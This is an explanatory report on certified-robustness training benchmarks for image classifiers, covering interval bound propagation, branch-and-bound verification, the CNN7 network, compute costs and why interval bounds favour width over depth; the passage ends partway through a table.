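# Standard networks and datasets in certified training benchmarks

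## What a certified training benchmark measures

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can then prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Changing a picture's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice can often make these networks give a wrong class with high confidence. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the network on perturbed pictures. It works well against the attacks people have tried but offers no guarantee against others. Certified training does offer a guarantee, but it lowers accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

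Researchers compare certified training methods using tables of paired percentages, nearly always for the same seven-layer network and the same few datasets. To understand these tables, readers need to know what the robustness proof covers and how it is obtained.

### The perturbation box and three accuracies

A proof has to cover a definite set of changes to an image. Certified training papers almost always define this set with the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest change to any single pixel value. With a perturbation radius of ε, an attacker may raise or lower each value independently by up to ε. The field measures ε on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight grey levels out of 255.

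The permitted images fill a box around the original. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). At ε = 2/255, each number can take up to five whole-number brightness levels, which gives as many as 5^3072 different images. That number has more than two thousand digits, so checking the images one by one is impossible.

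A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest. It is robust at an image if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the box, that is, if its smallest lead there is above zero. Benchmarks use three numbers to assess this property.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Some papers call this natural or clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, steps repeatedly in the direction that raises the network's error, and moves back to the edge whenever a step leaves the box. A failed attack does not prove that an image is robust. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points found no misclassified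 version at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true share of robust images.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier, a program that analyzes the whole box at once, proves that the network gives the correct class everywhere in the box. It can underestimate the share of images on which the network is robust, because a verifier can fail to prove robustness that exists. The true share lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

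The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy can be enormous. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network against PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and measured 72.41% adversarial accuracy and roughly zero certified accuracy. The zero is based on only ten test images, because they stopped after their verifier failed on each of the first ten within 1,000 seconds. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran 500 images and got 1.2% for a similar network at the same radius. The same test gave 17.4% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where *CTBench* again reports "≈0". Adversarial training leaves networks hard to verify, but the zeros in these tables are rough estimates.

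### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest verifier and the core of most training methods. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b. If the incoming intervals have centres μ and radii (half-widths) r, the outgoing intervals have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs don't affect the radii because, in the worst case, each input shifts in whichever direction moves the output further from its centre. For example, if a unit computes 2x − 3y + 0.7, with x and y each within 0.1 of 0.5, its centre is 0.2 and its radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its output lies in [−0.3, 0.7].

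The next step is usually a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval, and [−0.3, 0.7] becomes [0, 0.7]. Gowal and colleagues point out that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough to repeat at every training step.

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues illustrate interval bound propagation (IBP) on the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU turns that into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again, so y is never negative. The IBP bounds are exact here because y reaches both 0 (at x₁ = x₂ = 1) and 2.

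With one more unit, IBP can fail to certify a robust network. Let y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where y is the lead of the correct class over its only rival. Each ReLU lies in [0, 2], so IBP gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 on y and cannot certify the network. But the two ReLUs can't both equal 2, because x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1. The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust. IBP bounds each unit separately, as if all units could reach their worst cases at once, and the errors accumulate with more layers. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) gives a similar example in which the rival's score is always at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the interval bound allows it to be 0.6 above.

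An IBP check can fail because the network is not robust or because the bound is too loose. Gowal and colleagues showed that training can remove much of the looseness. A network trained to score well on its own IBP bounds ends up with weights for which those bounds are fairly tight.

### How the training methods differ

Ideally, training would minimise the worst error anywhere in the box. Nobody can compute that exactly at scale, so every method uses an estimate. Attacks underestimate the worst error, and IBP overestimates it. Networks from attack-based training are hard to verify, while networks from pure IBP training are easy to verify but have much lower standard accuracy.

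IBP training, as Gowal and colleagues formulated it, computes the error from interval bounds on the full box, and gradually widens the box from zero during training to keep it stable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. It keeps the interval bounds for the inner layers and uses linear functions to compute a tighter bound on the final output.

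The newer methods combine IBP with attacks. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, first attacks the image and then runs IBP only on a small box around the point the attack found. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which runs IBP through the first part of the network and an attack through the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

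*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) introduces two simpler methods. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack error and the IBP error. CC-IBP instead averages the class scores from the attack with the interval bounds on those scores, then computes a single error from the result. Adjusting one coefficient moves either method from pure adversarial training to pure IBP.

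Two recent methods add distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating an already trained network called the teacher. Both use a teacher trained adversarially. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP by also pulling the network's features, the activations just before the last layer, towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on clean ones, and adds the ordinary IBP error.

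Most of these mixed estimates can fall below the true worst case, so their designers call them unsound. This does not weaken the certificate, because a separate verifier produces the proof after training.

### What a complete verifier adds

IBP is an incomplete verifier, so when its bound fails to prove robustness, the network may or may not be robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. The standard technique is branch and bound, which Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) developed for neural networks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

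The two-unit network above shows how it works. The verifier first splits on whether x₁ + x₂ is positive. If it isn't, the ReLU on x₁ + x₂ outputs zero and y is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If it is, the verifier splits again on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive. If that isn't, the other ReLU outputs zero and y is again at least 0.5. In the remaining case both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, x₂ cancels, and y = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5. Together the three cases prove that y is at least 0.5, which one pass of IBP could not. In general, as Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) argue in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, a verifier that has split every ReLU faces only linear problems, which it can solve exactly.

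The number of cases can double with each split, so researchers set a time limit and count any image not verified in time as uncertified. Only unstable units, those whose input interval contains zero, need splitting, and certified training leaves few. For the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that IBP marks only 3.42% of units as unstable.

They also checked the same six networks with increasingly strong verifiers. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. MN-BaB is the complete verifier by Ferrari and colleagues. The last column is adversarial accuracy.

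| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Survives attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. The MTL-IBP network looks worthless when verified with IBP alone but ranks first under MN-BaB. At this radius, the tuned method gives the IBP error a weight of only 0.01, so training does little to make plain interval bounds succeed, and most of the certificates come from branch and bound.

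The choice among complete verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier De Palma uses, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At ε = 2/255, both certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on 15. This suggests that the two programs give roughly comparable results, although there was only one comparison per radius, on networks designed to be easy to verify.

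### Reading one line of the CTBench table

CTBench is both a code library and a benchmark. Mao and colleagues built it because researchers often copied published results for competing methods, which came from different verifiers and time limits, and tuned older methods poorly. They reimplemented the main methods in one codebase, trained them all on the same architecture, searched for good settings for each, and verified every result the same way. Verification starts with IBP and CROWN-IBP, then runs MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds on each image still undecided.

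One row of the main table covers MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255. Natural accuracy is 80.11% in the literature and 78.82% in CTBench, and certified accuracy is 63.24% and 64.41%. Adversarial accuracy is 67.69%. The CTBench figures are for the standard network, CNN7, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. It classifies 7,882 of the 10,000 test images correctly when they are unaltered. For 6,441 of these, the verifiers prove that changing each pixel value by up to two levels on the 0–255 scale cannot alter the answer. Another 328 withstood every attack tried but have no proof, so the true robust accuracy lies between 64.41% and 67.69%. Training took about 10 hours on one graphics card, and certification took about 75. With ordinary training, the same network reaches 91.27% natural accuracy but has no robustness guarantee.

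The row also reports only one run at one setting. Over three random seeds, Mao and colleagues report a mean certified accuracy of 64.00% with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the printed 64.41 is slightly above the mean. Compared with the literature result, CTBench gains 1.17 points of certified accuracy but loses 1.29 points of standard accuracy, so neither result is plainly better. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that because each method can trade one accuracy against the other, comparing single tuned points, such as CTBench's, which is tuned for certified accuracy, can mislead about which method is better. They would instead compare each method's whole Pareto front, the set of results in which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

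A benchmark entry has six parts: a dataset, a radius ε, a network, a training method, a verifier and a pair of accuracies. Authors compare training methods by the resulting accuracies. The dataset and network barely change from one paper to the next, and the rest of this report is about them.

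## The CNN7 network and why it became the standard

CNN7 is a convolutional neural network with seven weight layers: five convolutions, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and an output layer with one score per class. The design dates from 2018, and most recent certified training papers use the version that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) described in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. The network is small and rather dated for ordinary image classification but large for verification. When Gowal and colleagues first trained a network with these layers, it had significantly more hidden units than any verified network in the literature.

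### Counting units and parameters

A convolution slides a small filter, here 3×3 pixels, across the picture and computes one number at each position. Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel. The stride is the step between positions. With a border of zeros around the picture, stride 1 keeps the height and width the same, and stride 2 halves both. CNN7's convolutions have 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels, and only the third has stride 2. Every layer except the last applies a ReLU to each number it produces, and these ReLUs are the network's hidden units.

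On a CIFAR-10 image, CNN7's first convolution produces 64 grids of 32×32 numbers, or 65,536 hidden units. Each of its 64 filters has 3×3 weights for each of three colours plus one constant, so the layer has 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters. The fully connected layer links each of its 512 units to all 32,768 outputs of the last convolution, which takes almost 16.8 million weights.

| Layer | Output on CIFAR-10 | Hidden units | Parameters | Hidden units on TinyImageNet |
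|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 channels | 64×32×32 | 65,536 | 1,792 | 262,144 |
| Convolution, 64 channels | 64×32×32 | 65,536 | 36,928 | 262,144 |
| Convolution, 128 channels, stride 2 | 128×16×16 | 32,768 | 73,856 | 131,072 |
| Convolution, 128 channels | 128×16×16 | 32,768 | 147,584 | 131,072 |
| Convolution, 128 channels (stride 2 on TinyImageNet) | 128×16×16 | 32,768 | 147,584 | 32,768 |
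| Fully connected, 512 units | 512 | 512 | 16,777,728 | 512 |
| Output | 10 | none | 5,130 | none |
| Total | | 229,888 | 17,190,602 | 819,712 |

These totals match the 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters that Gowal and colleagues report for their largest CIFAR-10 network. Their layer list does not mention the border of zeros, but the network must have one, because without it there would be only about 156,000 units. Shi and colleagues list 32,768 inputs for the fully connected layer, which also fits a network with the border. Later versions use batch normalisation after each layer, which adds only 2,048 learned parameters.

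CNN7's fully connected layer holds about 98% of the parameters but 0.2% of the hidden units, while the first two convolutions hold 57% of the units and 0.2% of the parameters. A branch-and-bound verifier splits on hidden units, so a parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

TinyImageNet pictures are 64×64 pixels, so every convolution has four times as many positions to cover. To reduce the computation, Mao and colleagues double the stride of the last convolution in CTBench, so its output is again 128×16×16 and the fully connected layer keeps its size. The parameter count rises only from 17.2 to 17.3 million, entirely because there are 200 output classes instead of 10, while hidden units rise 3.6-fold to about 820,000. Without the doubled stride the network would have 67.6 million parameters and 918,000 units, so the change removes three quarters of the parameters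 but only a tenth of the units. On MNIST, with its 28×28 grey pictures, the same layers give 176,000 units and 13.3 million parameters.

### From three network sizes to one

In 2018 Wong, Schmidt and colleagues published a certified training method based on linear relaxations and tested it on a small and a large network. Gowal and colleagues reused both networks, renamed them small and medium, and added a third, called large, which is CNN7 without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10 the small network has 8,300 hidden units, the medium one 47,000 and the large one 230,000.

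They could train CNN7 because interval bounds are so quick to compute. For the small network on MNIST, one epoch (a pass through the training images) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step adversarial training and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues could not scale that last method beyond the medium network. CNN7 first served as evidence that IBP could handle larger networks than competing methods.

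Later work kept the seven layers. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the network with CROWN-IBP, and in 2020 Xu, Shi and colleagues used one with batch normalisation after the convolutions but not after the fully connected layer. Training remained slow and unstable. Shi and colleagues estimated that on CIFAR-10 the original IBP recipe took 3,200 epochs and 45 GPU-hours, and the original CROWN-IBP took about 100 GPU-hours.

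Shi and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the starting weights. In a layer whose units each have n inputs, the intervals widen on average by a factor of n/2 times the mean absolute weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way of drawing random starting weights, that factor is √n/4, which is about 45 for CNN7's fully connected layer, where n = 32,768. The product of the factors across all six hidden layers exceeds 100,000, so an untrained network's interval bounds are useless and training has to start from a tiny perturbation. Shi and colleagues instead draw weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1 in every layer.

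A second problem was that IBP training pushes ReLUs into inactivity, because a unit whose input interval lies wholly below zero outputs exactly zero and adds no width to the bounds. Such units also contribute nothing to classification. Shi and colleagues countered this with batch normalisation after every layer and a penalty during the early epochs. In CNN7 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, batch normalisation cut the share of permanently inactive units from 91% to 76%.

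Most of the gain came from adding batch normalisation after the fully connected layer, a step Xu and colleagues had left out. With plain IBP training over 160 epochs, certified accuracy averaged 30.6% without batch normalisation, 30.8% with it after the convolutions only, and 33.0% with it after the fully connected layer too. The new starting weights and the penalties then raised the average to 34.4%. These are means of five runs with standard deviations of about 0.3, so the gain from normalising after the convolutions alone is within the noise, but the later gains are not.

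Training CNN7 now took 160 epochs and 2.6 hours on one graphics card, which would make it attractive even without a comparison to other networks. Shi and colleagues also tried two more modern designs, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt, but each took over five hours on CIFAR-10 and gave no clear gain. Mao and colleagues later chose CNN7 because, they said, Shi and colleagues had found it uniformly better across settings. This slightly overstates the result, since the Wide-ResNet matched CNN7 under a shorter schedule.

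SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP all used CNN7, and CTBench followed them. By 2026, Kaulen and colleagues called it the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Habit probably reinforced the choice, since results copied from a competitor's paper are comparable only if the network is the same. Distillation has not brought in a larger network either, although it was designed to transfer a large network's knowledge to a small one. In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues give the teacher and student the same architecture.

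CNN7 had a rival for a while, a four-layer network. Balunović and Vechev used it in 2020 to test COLT, which combines adversarial and certified training one layer at a time, and De Palma and colleagues used it in 2022 for IBP-R, which adds an IBP penalty to adversarial training. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, COLT certified 27.5% of test images, while the best CNN7 of Shi and colleagues certified 35.0%. The training methods differed as well as the networks, so these results are weak evidence about which network is better. But the stronger methods that followed used CNN7, and the four-layer network dropped out of the main tables.

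### What the name leaves open

Two papers can both report results "on CNN7" and still differ in ways that affect the numbers, and the most troublesome difference is in batch normalisation. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so a verifier can treat the step as an affine layer. During training they are computed from the current batch of images, and papers differ in which images they use.

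Kaulen and colleagues list the conventions for computing batch normalization statistics. Shi and colleagues and the SABR paper compute them from unaltered images only. De Palma and colleagues use attacked images when computing the interval bounds and both kinds at test time. CTBench uses unaltered images throughout training, then recomputes the statistics over the whole training population for testing. Kaulen and colleagues say nobody knows whether the choice makes a decisive difference. Their own comparison uses De Palma's convention for SABR and MTL-IBP and Shi's for IBP and CROWN-IBP, which leaves a small uncontrolled difference between the older and newer methods.

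Mao and colleagues found faults in the earlier code. One affects gradient accumulation, in which a program splits a batch that is too large for the graphics card's memory into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. This should give the same result as processing the whole batch, but the older code normalised each piece by its own statistics, so the result depended on how the code split the batch. CTBench computes the statistics over the full batch first.

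The other fault came from mixing two sets of statistics in one training step. Typically the code ran the attack and computed the robust error with running averages from earlier batches, but computed the error on unaltered images with the current batch's statistics. The two errors then belonged to slightly different networks, and training on a weighted average of them did not work. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout, which made it possible to tune the weight on the robust error, as earlier work could not. At small radii, a weight below 1 improved both standard and certified accuracy. The best SABR network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 uses a weight of 0.7.

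It is hard to say how much the repairs improve certified accuracy. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy is 93.10%. The same settings in CTBench's code gave 93.18%, and further tuning gave 93.80%. Almost all of that gain comes from tuning, but plain IBP runs no attack, so the mixed-statistics fault hardly arises in this case. On a smaller five-layer network, Mao and colleagues' code reached certified accuracy between 1 and 11 points higher than De Palma's. Each program apparently ran with its own settings, so that gap can't be attributed to batch normalisation alone. Mao and colleagues argue that the effects of the repairs and the tuning can't be cleanly separated, because the repairs make some of the settings tunable.

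Published descriptions also differ on stride. Mao and colleagues state that they double it in the last convolution on TinyImageNet, while Kaulen and colleagues print a single CNN7 specification for all datasets, with stride 1 in that layer. Taken literally, this would give their TinyImageNet network four times as many parameters as CTBench's, although their code may well double the stride too. Input size also varies. Xu and colleagues cropped TinyImageNet images to 56×56 pixels, which leaves about 23% fewer hidden units in every convolution than the 64×64 input that Shi and colleagues restored.

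Width usually appears in the name. Plain "CNN7" means the version that starts with 64 channels. Narrow CNN7 halves the number of channels in every convolution and Wide CNN7 doubles it, while the fully connected layer stays at 512 units. On CIFAR-10, the narrow network has 115,000 hidden units and 8.5 million parameters, and the wide one has 459,000 hidden units and 35.2 million parameters. CNN5 has two fewer convolutions than CNN7, and CNN9 has two more.

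ℓ1 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It suits IBP because IBP's intervals widen in proportion to those same absolute values. Mao and colleagues added it mainly because networks trained with the published settings overfitted, and they tested it on IBP-trained networks. On TinyImageNet it raised certified accuracy from 19.04% to 19.82%, about four times the standard deviation between random seeds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 the best penalty gained 0.54 points, less than one standard deviation. At ε = 8/255 the smallest penalty they tried lowered accuracy by almost a point, so they turned it off.

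### What it costs to train and verify

Seven layers suit interval bounds, which loosen as depth grows, but the compute needed for training would keep the standard network small anyway. Mao and colleagues calculated the compute each method needs per training batch. In their formulas, T is the compute for one ordinary training step, M is the number of attack steps including restarts, and K is the number of classes. For TAPS, t is the compute for an ordinary step in the part of the network that interval bounds cover. The table lists the formulas with measured hours on one NVIDIA L4 graphics card.

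| Method | Cost per batch | Training, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Certification | Training, TinyImageNet at 1/255 | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | (M+1)T | 7.8 | not run in full | 28 | not run in full |
| IBP | 2T | 3.3 | 36 | 19 | 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 7.5 | 53 | 56 | 3.6 |
| SABR | (M+2)T | 6.7 | 44 | 31 | 5.0 |
| MTL-IBP | (M+2)T | 10 | 75 | 42 | 1.4 |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M+1)(T−t) | 31 | 31 | 78 | 4.2 |
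| STAPS | TAPS + (M+1)T | 12.5 | 83 | 92 | 7.2 |

The formulas predict training time only roughly. With eight attack steps and three restarts, M is 24, so SABR should take 13 times as long as IBP, but it took twice as long, presumably because an attack step takes less time than a full training step and every method shares some fixed overhead. The formula for TAPS grows with K because TAPS attacks each class separately. This explains why Mao and colleagues let the attack cover only the last ReLU layer on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but five ReLU layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. According to Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT takes as much computation as IBP plus an attack and one extra forward pass through the teacher.

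Verification can take a very long time, because a complete verifier's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of unstable units. In CTBench's MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10, IBP leaves 3.42% of units unstable, or about 7,900, which gives up to 2^7,900 cases. The verifier normally needs to check only a tiny fraction of these, but it never finishes on some images. At the usual limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying one network on the 10,000 test images could take nearly four months on one GPU.

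Actual running times are much shorter, since misclassified images need no proof and the fast verifiers settle many of the others. Most of the time probably goes on the few that remain. At the full time limit, the 328 undecided images in the MTL-IBP run on CIFAR-10 would have taken 91 hours, but the whole run took 75, so verification must have stopped early for some of them. The 1.4 hours for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet looks too low, since the 76 images left undecided there would have taken 21 hours at the full limit.

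How a network is trained affects verification time at least as much as its size does. Kaulen and colleagues took about 104 hours to verify each of their MTL-IBP networks for TinyImageNet, on a much faster GPU than CTBench's. They used a different verifier, but they had also given the IBP error a weight of only 0.001 in training, compared with 0.05 in CTBench. A lower weight puts less pressure on the network to have tight interval bounds, which leaves more images for branch and bound.

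Kaulen and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. That is a six- to sevenfold saving, although they report more than tenfold. The totals cover every network on a method's Pareto front, ten for MTL-IBP and eleven for SABR, so each network averaged between 130 and 145 hours at the long limit and about 21 at the short one. On TinyImageNet they needed 250 seconds to recover nearly the same front, and the saving was only about twofold. Longer limits raise certified accuracy but mostly leave the same networks on the front, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for choosing between settings and long ones for the final table.

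Even with a 100-second limit, complete verification takes too long to use during tuning, when each method needs hundreds of training runs. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 per method and benchmark and scored each network with incomplete verifiers only. The search for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues also checked whether these scores ranked the networks on the front in the same order as complete verification did. At ε = 8/255 the two rankings were almost identical for most methods, but for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 the rank correlation was only 0.33, over ten networks. Tuning is therefore least reliable for the method and radius where branch and bound helps most.

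The search takes longer with larger networks. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, it took 114 hours with CNN5, 182 with Narrow CNN7, 340 with CNN9 and 409 with Wide CNN7. Verification time varied less predictably with network size. Under a 300-second limit, Wide CNN7 averaged 14 seconds per image and Narrow CNN7 averaged 17, although the wide network has four times as many hidden units. Because the limit caps the time spent on each image, a larger network may end up with fewer certified images instead of a longer verification time. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the shorter limit may favour small networks.

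Memory is also a constraint, because a branch-and-bound verifier works on many cases at once and has to store bounds for each. Kaulen and colleagues ran as many cases at once as their hardware allowed, which was 1,024 for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for Wide CNN7 and only 16 on TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues trained a much larger network, with 1.8 million hidden units but only 8 million parameters, on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels. A complete solver was too slow to run on it, so they certified it with interval bounds alone.

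## Why interval bounds favour width over depth

Adding units to each layer makes a network wider, and adding layers makes it deeper. Ordinary image classifiers have gained a great deal from extra depth, but certified training has stayed at about seven layers, mainly because interval bounds loosen much faster with depth than with width. This effect is easiest to calculate in an untrained network. Training can undo much of the loosening, but doing so reduces accuracy.

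### How intervals widen from layer to layer

Shi and colleagues found that each untrained layer widens the intervals by a factor of n/2 times the mean absolute weight. The n appears because the width of a unit's interval is the sum of the widths of its n incoming intervals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The half comes from the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Random starting weights are as often negative as positive, so the intervals spread evenly around zero and the ReLU removes half of their width on average.

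With Xavier weights this factor, or gain, is proportional to √n. In CNN7, n is 27 in the first convolution, 576 in the next two and 1,152 in the last two, which gives gains of about 1.3, 6, 6, 8.5 and 8.5. Multiplying these by the fully connected layer's gain of 45 gives about 150,000. Doubling the channels in every convolution doubles n in every hidden layer but the first, so five gains rise by a factor of √2 and the product rises 5.7-fold. Adding one convolution with 128 channels raises the product 8.5-fold, and adding two raises it 72-fold.

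Shi and colleagues' rescaled weights keep the gain at 1 for any width and depth, but they also shrink the values that the network computes on ordinary images. By the same analysis, the variance of those values is multiplied by π/n at each layer. In CNN7's fully connected layer, their standard deviation falls to about 1% of what it was while the interval keeps its width, so the interval becomes about 100 times wider relative to the signal. Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme that keeps the variance of the signal constant, has a gain of 102 in the same layer with Gaussian weights, so the rescaling changes the scale of the bounds more than their tightness relative to the signal.

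Batch normalisation scales the signal back up, which undoes part of the effect. Shi and colleagues measured the logarithm of the total widening in CNN7 during the first epochs on CIFAR-10. In the first epoch it was 16.3 with ordinary starting weights and 11.6 with the rescaled ones, but by the fourth it was 11.9 and 11.2. Used alone, the rescaled weights did not raise certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, which averaged 32.4% with them and 33.0% without, with standard deviations of about 0.3. Combined with the warm-up penalties, they raised the average from 33.7% to 34.4%.

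### Cancelling signs and IBP tightness

An interval can be wide because the output really varies that much or because the bound is loose. To separate the two cases, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) defines tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that the two boxes are equally wide, and a tightness near 0 means that the IBP box is far wider than necessary.

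In a linear network, which has no ReLUs, the radii of the tightest output box and the IBP box both have exact formulas. With two layers and an input radius of ε, the tightest box has radii |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP box has radii |W₂||W₁|ε. The only difference is whether one takes absolute values after or before multiplying the matrices.

Suppose the first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes a + b and a − b. Both weight matrices are then

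| | | |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ = W₂ | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 | −1 |

The outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, so each can move by at most 2ε. IBP gives a and b a radius of 2ε each and adds them to get 4ε, which makes the tightness 0.5. The input x₂ reaches the first output through a with weight 1 and through b with weight −1, so its contributions cancel. IBP drops the signs before adding, so it counts both.

Changing every −1 to 1 makes IBP exact, but both outputs then equal 2(x₁ + x₂), so the network can no longer distinguish two inputs with the same sum. This is an extreme case of a general restriction. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for every input and every output, no two paths between them have opposite signs. In such a network, if raising x₁ raises both outputs and raising x₂ raises the first, then raising x₂ cannot lower the second. With ten inputs, ten outputs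 and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 input–output effects can have freely chosen signs, and these determine the rest. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, only 0.4% can.

### Why depth costs more than width

A network with d hidden units has d paths from each input to each output, and before training their signs are random, so they largely cancel. The sum of d terms with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d, so tightness falls like 1/√d. For Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula that is close to √(π/(2d)) when d is large. It gives about 0.056 for 500 units, roughly the size of CNN7's fully connected layer, and 0.028 for 2,000 units.

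Depth compounds the loss of tightness. By a corollary, the tightness of a deeper linear network is at most the two-layer value raised to half the number of layers, rounded down. With 500 units per layer, the two-layer value is 0.056, so the ceiling for seven layers is 0.056³, or about 0.0002, and the IBP box is more than 5,000 times wider than it needs to be. Quadrupling the width of every layer lowers this ceiling eightfold. Adding two layers lowers it 18-fold, as much as making every layer about seven times wider. The real tightness can be lower than the ceiling.

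ReLUs make interval bounds slightly tighter. About half of them output zero for a given image, which removes half the paths and leaves less to cancel. Mao and colleagues show that this raises the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of √2, and their simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In measurements on versions of CNN7, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

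Rescaling the weights doesn't change tightness. Dividing a weight matrix by 45 divides both the best box and the IBP box by 45, so their ratio stays the same, which is why the formula for tightness doesn't include the standard deviation of the weights. When Mao and colleagues tested this on networks with Shi's starting weights, adding layers slightly improved the IBP loss at initialisation, even though tightness fell exponentially. A small IBP loss at the start of training therefore doesn't show that the bounds are accurate.

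### What IBP training does to tightness

Only a change in the signs or relative sizes of the weights can raise tightness, and training on the IBP loss produces such a change. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step reducing the gap between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss never lowers tightness. They assume that every input–output pair has the same tightness, and that a change in the weights alters the best box proportionally much less than it alters the IBP box.

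For ReLU networks, the tightness of interval bounds had to be measured. The best box takes too long to compute, so the measurements used an extremely small box around each image, within which no ReLU switches on or off and the network is effectively linear. On a three-layer MNIST network, this approximation differed from an exact solver by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1.

The following results are for CIFAR-10 and the four-layer network that COLT and IBP-R used. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies of those two methods from the literature and measured the rest themselves.

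| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness at 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not reported | 0.007 | 69.3 | not reported |
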